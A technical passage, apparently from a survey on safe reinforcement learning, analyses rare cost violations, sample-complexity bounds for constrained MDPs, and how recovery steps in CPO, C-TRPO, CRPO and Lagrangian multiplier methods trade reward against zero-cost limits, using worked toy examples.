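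The gradient itself can also shrink. If a network computes $q$ from a parameter $x$ with the logistic function, the cost gradient for $x$ is $pq(1-q)$, which goes to zero as $q$ does. The relative noise is the same for $q$ and $x$, because changing the parameter rescales the gradient and its error by the same factor.

Small batches usually give no signal for reducing rare violations. If 0.1% of episodes have a violation, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain none, and their estimated cost gradient is exactly zero. The other batches give an estimated violation rate of at least 1%, which overstates the true rate at least tenfold.

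Replacing total costs with advantages hardly reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. At $p = 1$ and $q = 0.01$, a one-episode estimate of the gradient for $q$ has a variance of 99 with total costs and about 97 with exact advantages. A cost that rises gradually as the agent approaches an obstacle gives a signal in many more episodes, but it changes the problem, because an agent that passes close to the obstacle without touching it now has a positive cost.

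The absolute error in the estimated violation rate shrinks as violations become rarer. After 1,000 episodes, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points at a true rate of 40%, but only 0.1 points at a rate of 0.1%. A moderate amount of data can therefore show that a policy is nearly safe. Choosing among nearly safe policies takes more data, and whether collecting it is worthwhile depends on how often the designer will use the policy, because a violation rate of 0.1% means about a thousand violations in a million episodes.

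### States the agent no longer visits

An episode gives cost data only about the states the agent visits. In the two-step example, $n$ episodes produce about $np$ visits to the room. If $q = 0.8$, estimating $q$ from the recorded actions with a standard error of 0.05 takes 64 visits, or about 128 episodes at $p = 0.5$ and 6,400 at $p = 0.01$. If $p = 0$, the agent never visits the room, so $q$ can't be estimated from any number of episodes.

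At $p = 0$, the cost gradient $(q, p)$ is $(0.8, 0)$, so it also contains no information about how to change $q$. The Fisher matrix entry for $q$ is proportional to $p$, so it is zero too, and the trust region does not limit how far $q$ can move in one update. If the same network parameters control behaviour inside and outside the room, $q$ can drift in either direction without affecting the recorded cost.

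The missing data concern reward as much as safety. In one version of the room, the safe action costs nothing, as before. In another, both actions cost 1. An agent that never enters records identical zero-cost episodes in both versions. But a policy that minimises cost first and then maximises reward always enters the first room and never enters the second. From its episodes, the agent can confirm that staying out is safe, but it can't tell whether an equally safe policy would earn more.

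*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic conflict in learning under safety constraints. A learner that uses only policies it already knows to be safe may not get the data it needs to find the best safe policy. The agent has to enter the room to find out what happens there, possibly before it has learned to act safely inside. In a simulator this harms nobody, and the designer can also start some episodes inside the room. But the designer then has to know which neglected states matter, and a large problem may have too many to try them all.

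### Errors in the estimated and recorded cost

To reduce noise, many methods train a second network to predict the future cost of an action from earlier episodes. Its predictions use far more data than a single batch, but they contain errors. Choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost therefore favours actions whose cost the network underestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true expected cost of 0.1, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the ten predictions is then about 0.023 on average, less than a quarter of the true cost.

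When the network underestimates the cost of an action, the agent tends to correct the error by taking the action and recording its real cost. Overestimates can last much longer. If the network predicts a cost of 0.8 for entering the room and the agent stops entering, no new data will lower the prediction, even if the agent would now act safely inside. Overestimates can therefore leave the agent with a policy that is safe but earns little reward.

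Harms that the cost function omits are a separate problem, and more episodes don't help with them. Suppose that the safe action inside the room avoids a collision but ruins the floor, and that the cost counts only collisions. If ruining the floor is as bad as a collision, the real expected harm is

$$pq + p(1-q) = p,$$

whatever the value of $q$. The recorded cost is still $pq$. Lowering $q$ from 0.8 to 0 at $p = 1$ reduces the recorded cost from 0.8 to 0 and does nothing about the real harm. In this version, only staying out is safe, yet the recorded data favour the policy that always enters.

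Unreliable sensors are less serious if their failures are random. If a sensor detects 90% of violations, whatever the agent does, then $n$ episodes with no detected violations give an upper bound of about $3/(0.9n)$ on the violation rate per episode. But if the sensor misses every collision from behind, the same record gives no bound on those collisions. Training may even make them more frequent, since the agent isn't penalised for reversing into things.

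### The sample size behind a guarantee

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) examines how much data any method would need, even under very favourable conditions. The learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it chooses, which removes the problem of unvisited states. It knows the reward and cost functions and only needs to learn the transition probabilities.

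The paper compares two goals for a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy's expected reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible policy's, and its cost may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, the same reward requirement applies, but the cost may not exceed the limit at all. Apart from logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples that suffice are

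$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

$\zeta = d - \min_\pi J_c(\pi)$ is the gap between the limit $d$ and the lowest achievable $J_c$, and Slater's condition is that $\zeta > 0$. (In the paper, the constraint is a minimum on a second reward, which is equivalent.) The relaxed goal takes no more data than an unconstrained problem. The strict goal takes more by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is 10,000 for $\zeta = 1$ and a million for $\zeta = 0.1$.

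An example with two actions shows where the extra factor comes from. One action earns a total reward of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and has an expected cost of $d + \zeta$. The other earns nothing and has an expected cost of $d - \zeta$. The best feasible policy picks each half the time and earns 50. Suppose the learner overestimates the cost of the second action by 0.1. If $\zeta = 1$, it has to choose that action about 53% of the time to meet the limit, and its reward falls to 47.4. If $\zeta = 0.1$, the estimated cost of the second action equals the limit, so the learner has to choose it every time and earns nothing.

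In general, Vaswani and colleagues calculate that a small error in the cost estimate reduces reward in proportion to the error divided by $(1-\gamma)\zeta$. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$ in reward, the learner must estimate the cost to within about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with this smaller number in the relaxed formula gives the strict one. Their method also lowers the cost limit slightly while computing the policy, so that leftover errors don't lead to a violation.

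They also prove that no method can do substantially better on the hardest problems. If a method succeeds at the strict goal with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for small $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ and for $\gamma$ close to 1, then in the worst case it needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{SA\,\ln(1/4\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^5}$$

samples. The proof uses a family of $SA+1$ problems with the same layout. Each differs from a reference problem in at most one transition probability, which controls how long one particular action keeps the agent in one particular state. The difference is too small to matter for reward alone, but it changes which policies meet the limit. A learner therefore has to sample every action in every state often enough to detect it. This is a worst-case result, and a problem with clearly separated costs may need far less data.

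The lower bound grows without limit as the room to spare, $\zeta$, goes to zero. A hard constraint leaves no room to spare, because costs are never negative and $\zeta$ therefore cannot exceed $d$, which is zero. The theorem does not cover $\zeta = 0$, but a simple example shows why no finite sample size can work for every problem there. Suppose one action earns nothing and is always safe, while another earns 1 and is unsafe with probability $\eta$, which may be zero. If $\eta = 0$, a learner that guarantees near-best reward has to choose the second action after seeing only safe outcomes. If $\eta = 10^{-7}$, a million samples of that action are all safe about 90% of the time. The learner then sees the same data, makes the same choice and breaks the hard constraint.

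The violation in this example is tiny, and any practical tolerance would allow it. The relaxed formula contains no $\zeta$, so getting close to zero cost doesn't become harder as the room to spare disappears. Only the combination of exactly zero cost and near-best reward is unattainable. A designer who cares only about safety can choose the first action without any sampling. The example also depends on randomness in the environment. In a deterministic environment with known costs, one sample of each state and action is enough to learn its outcome.

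When the limit is positive, a further difficulty is that the method needs $\zeta$ as an input. Vaswani and colleagues show that the learner can estimate it to within a factor of two from about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ further samples. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that $\zeta$ is difficult to estimate in practice, but that any positive lower bound on it will do if the learner collects correspondingly more data. The dependence on $\zeta$ extends from discounted totals to long-run average reward, for which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds that a sample size growing as $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ suffices for the strict goal.

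This simulator lets the learner jump to any state, but a robot has to reach each state by acting. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study learning under this restriction, in episodes of $H$ steps. They prove that about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes suffice for the relaxed goal and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for the strict one. These are the same formulas as before, with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The method overestimates the reward and underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried, so the agent tries them and fills the gaps in its data, at the risk of violating the constraint during training. The paper assumes a cost limit above zero, so its guarantee doesn't cover a hard constraint.

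### Learning with an unknown safe policy

Li and colleagues assume the learner knows less, but they set a stricter safety requirement. They assume that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, but the learner doesn't know this policy or its constraint costs. After an initial phase, every policy the learner uses must be safe. Their method handles several rewards at once, but the safety argument is the same with one reward.

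In the initial phase, two algorithms make opposing adjustments. After each episode, one shifts weight towards the constraints that the agent is closest to breaking, and the other changes the policy to lower the weighted cost. For each constraint, the learner also keeps a running total of how far the recorded costs fall below the limit. The phase ends when the smallest total exceeds a threshold that grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, because a total that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

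The learner builds a safe policy from the ones it has used by picking one uniformly at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. Some of these policies may be unsafe, but their average cost is within every limit. With high probability, the learner's cautious estimate of the new policy's margin is at most the true margin and at least half the largest margin that any policy could achieve.

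From then on, the learner searches for reward using high estimates of reward and high estimates of cost. If a new policy might break a limit, the learner mixes it with the safe one. For example, let the limit be 1, let the safe policy cost 0.5, and let the high estimate for the new policy be 2. Using the safe policy in two thirds of the episodes gives an expected cost of at most

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 2 = 1.$$

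Each such mixture counts as safe because its average cost meets the limit, even if the new policy alone exceeds the limit in the remaining third of the episodes.

The theorem bounds the total violation over the whole of training, however long it lasts. Let $\varrho$ be the largest margin that any policy can keep under all the limits at once, let $m$ be the number of constraints, and let $L$ be the number of steps that each constraint covers, either 1 or $H$. With high probability, the total is at most $L\,t_s$, where the length $t_s$ of the initial phase is at most on the order of

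$$\frac{H^4S^2A + mL^2}{\varrho^2}$$

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. All violations occur in this phase, and the final policy has none. But the bound is large even for small problems. With ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode and one constraint, the expression is about 4 million for $\varrho = 1$ and 400 million for $\varrho = 0.1$. It is an upper bound, so the real phase may be much shorter.

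A small margin also slows the search for reward. The bound on the remaining loss of reward is proportional to $1/\varrho^2$ and to one over the square root of the number of later episodes, at least when the margin is small. Halving the margin therefore requires about 16 times as many later episodes to guarantee the same bound.

A learner that knows a safe policy in advance needs much less initial exploration. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller. The learner then only has to run this controller, without any violations, until it knows the controller's cost well enough. For a single constraint on one time step, a margin of 0.1, a million training episodes and a 5% chance of failure, their formula limits this initial phase to about 14,600 episodes.

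Neither version works at a limit of zero, because a policy strictly below the limit would need a negative cost. A designer could set the limit to 0.01, but the margin would then be at most 0.01. With a margin that small, the bound on the initial phase in the small problem above would rise to at least 40 billion episodes.

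## Where does an update lead if it follows the cost signal alone?

Training can reach the safest policy without identifying it, provided the updates keep lowering the expected cost until no lower cost is possible. The simplest rule of this kind is the recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers cost as much as the trust region allows.

### The monotone-descent argument

If no update raises the expected cost $J_c$, the sequence of costs must converge, because $J_c$ can't fall below zero. But the limit may be higher than the lowest attainable cost. For example, costs of 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, 0.225 and so on, where each drop is half the previous one, converge to 0.2 even if zero is attainable.

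Some published guarantees only rule out an increase in constraint violation. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise a policy in proportion to how far its cost exceeds the limit. They prove that if the penalty is large enough, the violation never increases from one update to the next, whatever the starting policy. Under this theorem alone, the violation could still stall above zero.

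To rule out stalling, each update must achieve a fixed share of the cost decrease available to it. Wagner and colleagues prove by contradiction that this is enough in finite problems with exact updates. They suppose that the cost converges to 0.2 although some policy has zero cost. Because the action probabilities lie in a bounded set, a subsequence of the policies converges to a limiting policy, which also costs 0.2. A new policy can then be built whose state-action visit frequencies are 90% those of the limiting policy and 10% those of the zero-cost policy. Cost is linear in these frequencies, so the new policy costs 0.18.

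A mixture of the limiting policy and the zero-cost policy lies inside the trust region around the limiting policy if the zero-cost policy's share is small enough. Suppose 10% is small enough. Late in training, some policies are almost identical to the limiting policy, so a similar mixture lies inside their trust regions too. A recovery step from one of them would reduce the cost to about 0.18 or less, so the cost could not have converged to 0.2. The same contradiction follows if an update achieves only half of the largest possible decrease, so updates can also take reward into account.

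The proof holds for any starting policy, but it assumes that the update can compare the true costs of all policies in the trust region, including the effects of their behaviour in states that the agent no longer visits. A practical method has only an estimate of the gradient at the current policy.

### When the gradient is enough

Following the gradient could fail because the expected cost is not a convex function of the policy. In the two-step example, averaging the parameters of two zero-cost policies gave a policy with a cost of 0.2. Non-convex functions can have local minima, where every small change to the policy raises the cost even though a distant policy has a lower cost.

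Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, show when this can't happen. They consider finite problems in which the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Their result concerns reward, but cost is just reward with the opposite sign. Let $\nu_\pi(s)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, let $\nu_*(s)$ be the same share for a safest policy, and let $J_c^*$ be the least attainable cost. Then

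$$J_c(\pi) - J_c^* \;\le\; \Big(\max_s \frac{\nu_*(s)}{\nu_\pi(s)}\Big)\; \max_{\bar\pi}\, \langle \pi - \bar\pi,\; \nabla_\pi J_c(\pi)\rangle.$$

The last factor is the largest decrease in cost that the gradient predicts for a move to any other policy $\bar\pi$. If this decrease is zero and the first factor is finite, the current policy has the lowest possible cost. This property is called gradient domination.

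The proof starts from an identity for the difference in cost between two policies. The gap between the current policy and a safest one is at most the sum over states of the best available improvement, weighted by how often that safest policy visits each state. The gradient measures the same improvements but weights them by the current policy's visits. Replacing the safest policy's weights with the current policy's multiplies the bound by at most the first factor. In the two-step example, the largest decrease according to the gradient is $2pq$, from setting both probabilities to zero. The true gap is $pq$, so descent can stall only where the cost is already zero.

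The first factor is infinite if a safest policy needs a state that the current policy never reaches. Suppose that an agent has to leave a building through one of two doors. Behind door A, half of all episodes end in a violation, whatever the agent does. Door B leads to a room where the agent acts unsafely with probability $q = 0.8$, but could learn to be perfectly safe. If the agent picks door B with probability $b$, its expected cost is

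$$J_c = 0.5(1-b) + bq,$$

and the cost gradient for $(b, q)$ is $(q - 0.5,\; b)$. From $b = 0.1$, this gradient is $(0.3, 0.1)$, so plain descent closes off door B faster than it improves the behaviour behind it. Descent in small steps keeps $b^2 - (q-0.5)^2$ constant, and $b$ reaches zero while $q$ is still 0.78. The agent then uses door A forever at a cost of 0.5, although the least attainable cost is zero.

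Start states that cover the whole problem prevent this. If a tenth of the training episodes begin in the room, $q$ keeps falling even when the policy never chooses door B. Once $q$ drops below 0.5, door B becomes the safer choice and $b$ rises to 1. In general, $\nu_\pi(s)$ is at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the probability of starting in $s$, so the first factor is finite if every state has some chance of being a start state. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that ordinary gradient methods can't avoid this dependence on coverage, even with exact gradients.

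The natural gradient is much less sensitive to coverage. It divides the weak cost gradient for $q$ by an equally weak Fisher entry, so $q$ falls at a rate of $q(1-q)$ however rarely the agent enters the room. In the door problem, $b$ dips only from 0.1 to 0.082 before it starts to rise. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and a softmax policy, the natural gradient comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in at most

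$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}$$

updates, provided that the reward (here, the cost) of each step lies between 0 and 1. A softmax policy gives each action a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 2,000 updates for any number of states. With sampled data, the gradient for the room would rest on very few visits, so this advantage is partly theoretical.

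Ordinary gradient descent on the softmax scores also converges to the optimum if every state has a positive start probability. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the gap to the optimum then shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates.

All of these results require a policy class that contains every policy. Suppose a robot aims at one point on a wall with two gaps, and its policy network can only shift the aim point. Passing through the left gap causes a collision 10% of the time, while the right gap is safe. Between the gaps, the robot always hits the wall. If the policy starts out aiming at the left gap, small updates can't move the aim to the right gap without raising the cost, so the collision rate stays at 10%. A policy with a separate probability for each aim point could shift probability directly from one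 gap to the other.

### Three routes to zero cost

Even when the cost does reach its minimum, the update rule determines which of the tied safest policies training ends at. A direct calculation for the two-step example, with exact gradients and very small steps from $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, gives the following results:

| Cost-only update | Final $p$ | Final $q$ | Final cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
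| Gradient descent on the probabilities | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient descent on softmax scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural gradient | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| *Best zero-cost policy* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With plain descent on the probabilities, $p$ falls at rate $q$ and $q$ falls at rate $p$. This keeps $p^2 - q^2$ constant, because its derivative is $-2pq + 2pq = 0$. It starts at $0.25 - 0.64 = -0.39$, so when $p$ reaches zero, $q$ is $\sqrt{0.39} \approx 0.62$. The agent becomes safe by staying out of the room, but it would still act unsafely inside more often than not. If the agent starts from $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$ instead, the same rule ends at $p \approx 0.62$ and $q = 0$.

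With softmax scores, a probability changes slowly when it is close to 0 or 1. Here $p$ changes at a rate of $-p^2q(1-p)^2$ and $q$ at a rate of $-pq^2(1-q)^2$. The unsafe action's probability, $q$, starts at 0.8 and changes slowly there, so $p$ falls much faster at first. When $p$ reaches 0.05, $q$ is still about 0.56. Both then approach zero, with $p$ about 80 times smaller than $q$. Near the end, the cost is roughly $1/(2t)$, where $t$ is the sum of the step sizes so far, so progress becomes very slow.

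The natural gradient lowers $p$ at a rate of $qp(1-p)$ and $q$ at a rate of $q(1-q)$. The ratio

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-p}$$

then stays at its starting value of 0.2. It compares the probability of a safe visit with the probability of staying out. At $q = 0$, it gives $p/(1-p) = 0.2$, or $p = 1/6$. The final policy is the starting policy conditioned on no violation. Out of 100 episodes at the start of training, the agent stays out in 50, visits safely in 10 and commits a violation in 40. If we delete the 40 violations, 10 of the remaining 60 episodes enter the room.

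Exact recovery steps also end at a reward of 1/6, even if the trust region is large. Among all policies with a given violation rate, the one with the smallest divergence from the current policy multiplies the probabilities of the two harmless outcomes by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. With $\delta = 0.01$, the first recovery step lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.444 and $q$ from 0.8 to 0.749. After ten steps, the violation rate is below 0.1% and the reward has dropped to about 0.167.

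All of these updates lower $p$ while $q$ is high, because entering the room then looks dangerous. Once $q$ is close to zero, entering is harmless, but the cost gradient does not raise $p$ again.

The loss can be far greater if the reward lies behind several hazards. Suppose the agent has to pass ten hazards in a row after entering, and initially acts unsafely at each one with probability 0.8. The natural gradient then multiplies the odds of entering by $0.2^{10}$. If the odds start even, the final probability of entering is about one in ten million. Yet a policy that always enters and passes every hazard safely also has zero cost.

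### The recovery step in CPO

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, includes a recovery step. If some step in the trust region satisfies the linearised cost limit, CPO picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If none does, it takes the step

$$v = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_c^\top F^{-1} g_c}}\;F^{-1}g_c,$$

which follows the natural cost gradient to the edge of the trust region. A line search may shorten it. From the starting point of the two-step example with $\delta = 0.01$, this formula gives $p = 0.442$ and $q = 0.754$, close to the exact recovery step.

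Achiam and colleagues introduced this recovery step to repair occasional mistakes. In their theory, training starts from a feasible policy, but approximation errors can push a later one over the limit. They justify the step's direction with a limiting argument. As the overlap between the trust region and the feasible region shrinks to nothing, the best feasible step becomes the recovery step. Under a hard constraint, however, the first policy usually has a positive cost, so training begins with a long run of recovery steps, which become the main method.

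To build in a safety margin, they also add to the cost a learned model's estimate of how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Like any cost that rises near a hazard, this estimate gives a signal in more episodes but also penalises harmless near misses.

A recovery step may be longer than necessary if the limit is close. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) calculates the shortest parameter change that should bring the cost down to the limit, according to the linear approximation. The length of this change is the violation divided by the length of the cost gradient, so the step is longer where the cost surface is flatter. Each update aims for only a fraction of this correction, because noisy gradients make the full step too aggressive. The update also includes a reward term, without which adjusting the step length would not protect reward. In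 the two-step example at $d = 0$, the full correction moves the agent to $p = 0.14$ and $q = 0.58$ in a single update.

### How recovery steps lock in low reward

Wagner and colleagues prove that, in their version of the two-step example, CPO's exact updates can never raise the probability of entering, $p$. Suppose a recovery step raised it, for instance from $(p, q) = (0.5, 0.8)$ to $(0.51, 0.74)$. The policy $(0.5, 0.74)$ has a lower cost, 0.370 instead of 0.377, and is closer to the current policy because it leaves $p$ unchanged. So $(0.51, 0.74)$ can't minimise cost within the trust region.

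The comparison works whenever the new $q$ is above zero, which the trust region guarantees. The trust region also keeps $p$ above zero, so under a hard constraint CPO never enters its feasible phase. The reward therefore never rises above its starting value of 0.5, although a reward of 1 is attainable. The calculation above shows that the reward falls to 1/6.

The policy is less likely to stay locked when costs are estimated. At a violation rate of 0.03%, about 97% of batches of 100 episodes contain no violation, so CPO treats the policy as feasible and takes a full reward step. At $\delta = 0.01$, this step raises $p$ from 0.167 to about 0.22. By then $q$ is about 0.0016, so $p$ can keep rising without causing many violations. Sampling error could therefore undo most of the damage in this small example.

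This escape depends on batches without violations, which are rare in a task with many hazards. Wagner and colleagues report that CPO often earns little reward in their experiments with zero-cost limits, so the problem also affects inexact updates.

### A trust region that ends before the limit

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) introduces C-TRPO, a method developed from CPO and meant to avoid the need for recovery. CPO's cost limit only affects an update when the policy is already close to the boundary, where noisy estimates tend to carry it back and forth across. C-TRPO instead changes the measure of distance so that policies near the limit count as far away.

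Let $m = d - J_c(\pi)$ be the margin of a new policy and $m_k$ the margin of the current one. With a logarithmic barrier, the exact version of the new distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \;+\; \kappa\Big(\frac{m_k}{m} - 1 - \ln\frac{m_k}{m}\Big),$$

where the positive number $\kappa$ sets the weight of the barrier. If the current margin is 1, the term in brackets is 0.31 for a new margin of 0.5, 6.7 for a margin of 0.1 and 94 for a margin of 0.01. It becomes infinite as the margin goes to zero, so every policy in the trust region is strictly feasible. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a single update can use up at most about 13% of the current margin.

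An exact version of this method would never violate the cost limit if it started from a feasible policy. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that, as its steps shrink towards zero, the method becomes a natural gradient method that converges globally to the best feasible policy. They contrast this with methods that add a barrier to the reward, which changes the objective and so shifts the optimum.

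The practical version of C-TRPO has to predict the new policy's cost from the current policy's data. If estimation errors push the policy over the cost limit, C-TRPO takes recovery steps until the policy is feasible again. Under a hard constraint ($d = 0$), no policy has a positive margin, so the barrier is undefined everywhere. C-TRPO can then only take recovery steps, and it has the same lock-in problem as CPO.

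### Switching between reward and cost

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) also takes cost-only steps, but it stops them slightly earlier. At each update, it estimates the current policy's cost. If the estimate is at most $d + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a small tolerance, CRPO adds the policy to a list and takes a step that only aims to raise reward. Otherwise, it takes a step that only aims to lower cost. With several constraints, it may lower the cost for any one that the policy violates. At the end, it returns a policy drawn at random from the list.

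The tolerance is enough to break the lock in the two-step example. Suppose that $d = 0$ and $\eta = 0.01$, and CRPO takes small natural gradient steps. Cost steps first lower $p$ to about 0.175 and $q$ to about 0.057, where the cost is 0.01. Each reward step then raises $p$ and pushes the cost over the tolerance, and a cost step lowers $q$ a little and $p$ even less. The policy moves along the curve $pq = 0.01$ until the agent almost always enters and acts unsafely about once in a hundred visits. The reward rises from 0.175 to nearly 1.

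But the cost stays near 0.01, because nothing in CRPO pushes it lower. With $\eta = 0$ and exact costs, the reward steps would never start and $p$ would end at 1/6. CRPO therefore avoids the lock by using a small positive cost limit.

To reach a zero-cost policy in the long run, the tolerance has to shrink as training gets longer. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for natural gradient steps on softmax policies in finite problems. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ updates, they choose a tolerance on the order of

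$$\frac{\sqrt{SA}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}}.$$

With high probability, the returned policy's expected shortfall in reward relative to the best feasible policy and its expected excess cost are both at most of this order. No update needs to start from a feasible policy. The theorem doesn't assume Slater's condition, so it also applies at $d = 0$ if zero-cost policies exist.

The proof has to show that CRPO doesn't use all its updates to lower the cost. A cost step only happens when the current policy costs noticeably more than the best feasible policy, so lowering the cost also tends to bring the two policies closer together. Because the starting distance between them is finite, only a limited number of cost steps can occur in a row. In the proof by Xu and colleagues, either the list becomes long enough for the reward steps to improve the policy sufficiently, or the policies on it already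 earn at least as much reward on average as the best feasible policy.

The theorem guarantees that every policy on the list keeps to the cost limit, apart from the tolerance and the estimation error, but it bounds the reward only for their average. In the two-step example, the earliest policy on the list earns a reward of just 0.175. The theorem also doesn't cover the last policy of training, which a designer would normally keep.

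Even for a small problem with ten states, four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound in the theorem falls to 0.1 only after about four million updates, ignoring constant factors. Each update also needs value estimates for every state and action, and the number of estimation steps per update grows roughly in proportion to $T$. For neural networks with one hidden layer, Xu and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra error proportional to $1/w^{1/8}$, where $w$ is the width of the layer, so halving this error requires a layer 256 times as wide.

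Accurate value estimates are a strong requirement here. In the problem with ten hazards, the first updates to reduce cost could make the agent visit the room so rarely that it has hardly any data on whether entering would now be safe. Wagner and colleagues observe that CRPO and similar methods focus almost entirely on cost when violations are frequent or hard to remove.

### The case for recovery steps

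The main argument for cost-only steps is that they put safety first without having to weigh it against reward. Even a large reward cannot push a recovery step towards a higher cost. A method that combines the two signals needs a multiplier, and if the multiplier is too small, a large reward can outweigh the cost.

Recovery steps also respond to violations immediately, whereas a learned multiplier grows gradually while the policy violates the limit and shrinks gradually afterwards. Belouadah and colleagues say this leads to unsafe behaviour while the multiplier is small and excessive caution once it is large. CRPO changes direction as soon as its cost estimate crosses the threshold, and has no multiplier to initialise or tune. CPO uses multipliers in its feasible phase, but calculates them from scratch for each update instead of learning them over time.

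How much reward these steps sacrifice depends on the starting policy. In the two-step example, the natural gradient takes an agent from $(p_0, q_0)$ to a final entry probability of

$$p = \frac{p_0(1-q_0)}{1-p_0q_0}.$$

If the agent starts at $p_0 = 0.5$ and already acts safely in 99% of its visits, $p$ falls only to 0.497. If it acts safely in 1% of them, $p$ falls to 0.01. Cost-only updates are therefore reasonable for removing the last few violations from a competent policy, such as one trained from careful human demonstrations, but they work poorly for an agent that has not yet learned how to behave near the hazards, because its quickest way to lower the cost is to stay away.

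## Can a price on cost steer learning to the safest policy?

The most common alternative to cost-only updates keeps reward in every update and charges the agent a price for each unit of cost. The price is the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, and the resulting objective is called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so maximising $L$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The update direction is $g_r - \lambda g_c$. At the starting point of the two-step example it is

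$$(1, 0) - \lambda\,(0.8, 0.5) = (1 - 0.8\lambda,\; -0.5\lambda).$$

Any positive price lowers $q$, the probability of acting unsafely in the room. A price above 1.25 also lowers $p$, the probability of entering.

A designer rarely knows the right price in advance, so most methods adjust it during training:

$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit. This rule comes from treating training as a game in which the policy maximises $L$ and the multiplier minimises it. If a policy breaks the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ makes $L$ as low as one likes. If it meets the limit, the lowest value of $L$ is $J_r$, at $\lambda = 0$. The policy that does best against the worst price is therefore the best feasible policy.

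### Why a fixed price may not be enough

Even the right price may not identify the right policy. In the earlier problem with two actions, one earns 100 and costs $d + 1$, and the other earns nothing and costs $d - 1$. The best feasible policy chooses each half the time. The agent prefers the first action at any price below 50 and the second at any price above 50. At exactly 50, all mixtures of the two score the same, so the price does not favor the feasible ones.

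*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three locations, a base and two monitoring sites. From the base, the agent must move to one of the sites. At a site, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and should otherwise be at the base as much as possible. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at each location solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

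The Lagrangian for this problem gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ for each step at one of the two sites. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy stays at that site forever. If both equal 1, every policy gets the same reward. No pair of weights makes a policy that meets the requirements the only optimal one.

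The general reason is that an ordinary decision problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a constrained one may need a policy that randomises. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that the correct price turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one. It makes an exception for limits close to the lowest or highest attainable value, where one term dominates the objective. A hard constraint is at this extreme, since no policy can have a cost below zero.

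### The average policy and the last one

If no fixed multiplier gives the right policy, an adaptive one may keep changing. In the three-location problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained a policy by gradient steps and adjusted the multipliers after each of 400,000 short rollouts. The weight on the first site passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy only switched to staying there after about 390,000. By then the weight had overshot, and the agent had to make up a larger deficit. The agent spent the right amount of time at each site on average, but its policy at any given moment was wrong.

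Their theorem has the same form. If some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, the whole sequence of actions meets the requirements in the long run and earns close to the best reward. The theorem doesn't cover the policy at the end of training. To address this, they give the multipliers to the policy as an input and keep adjusting them after deployment, so the agent keeps switching between policies that are each wrong on their own.

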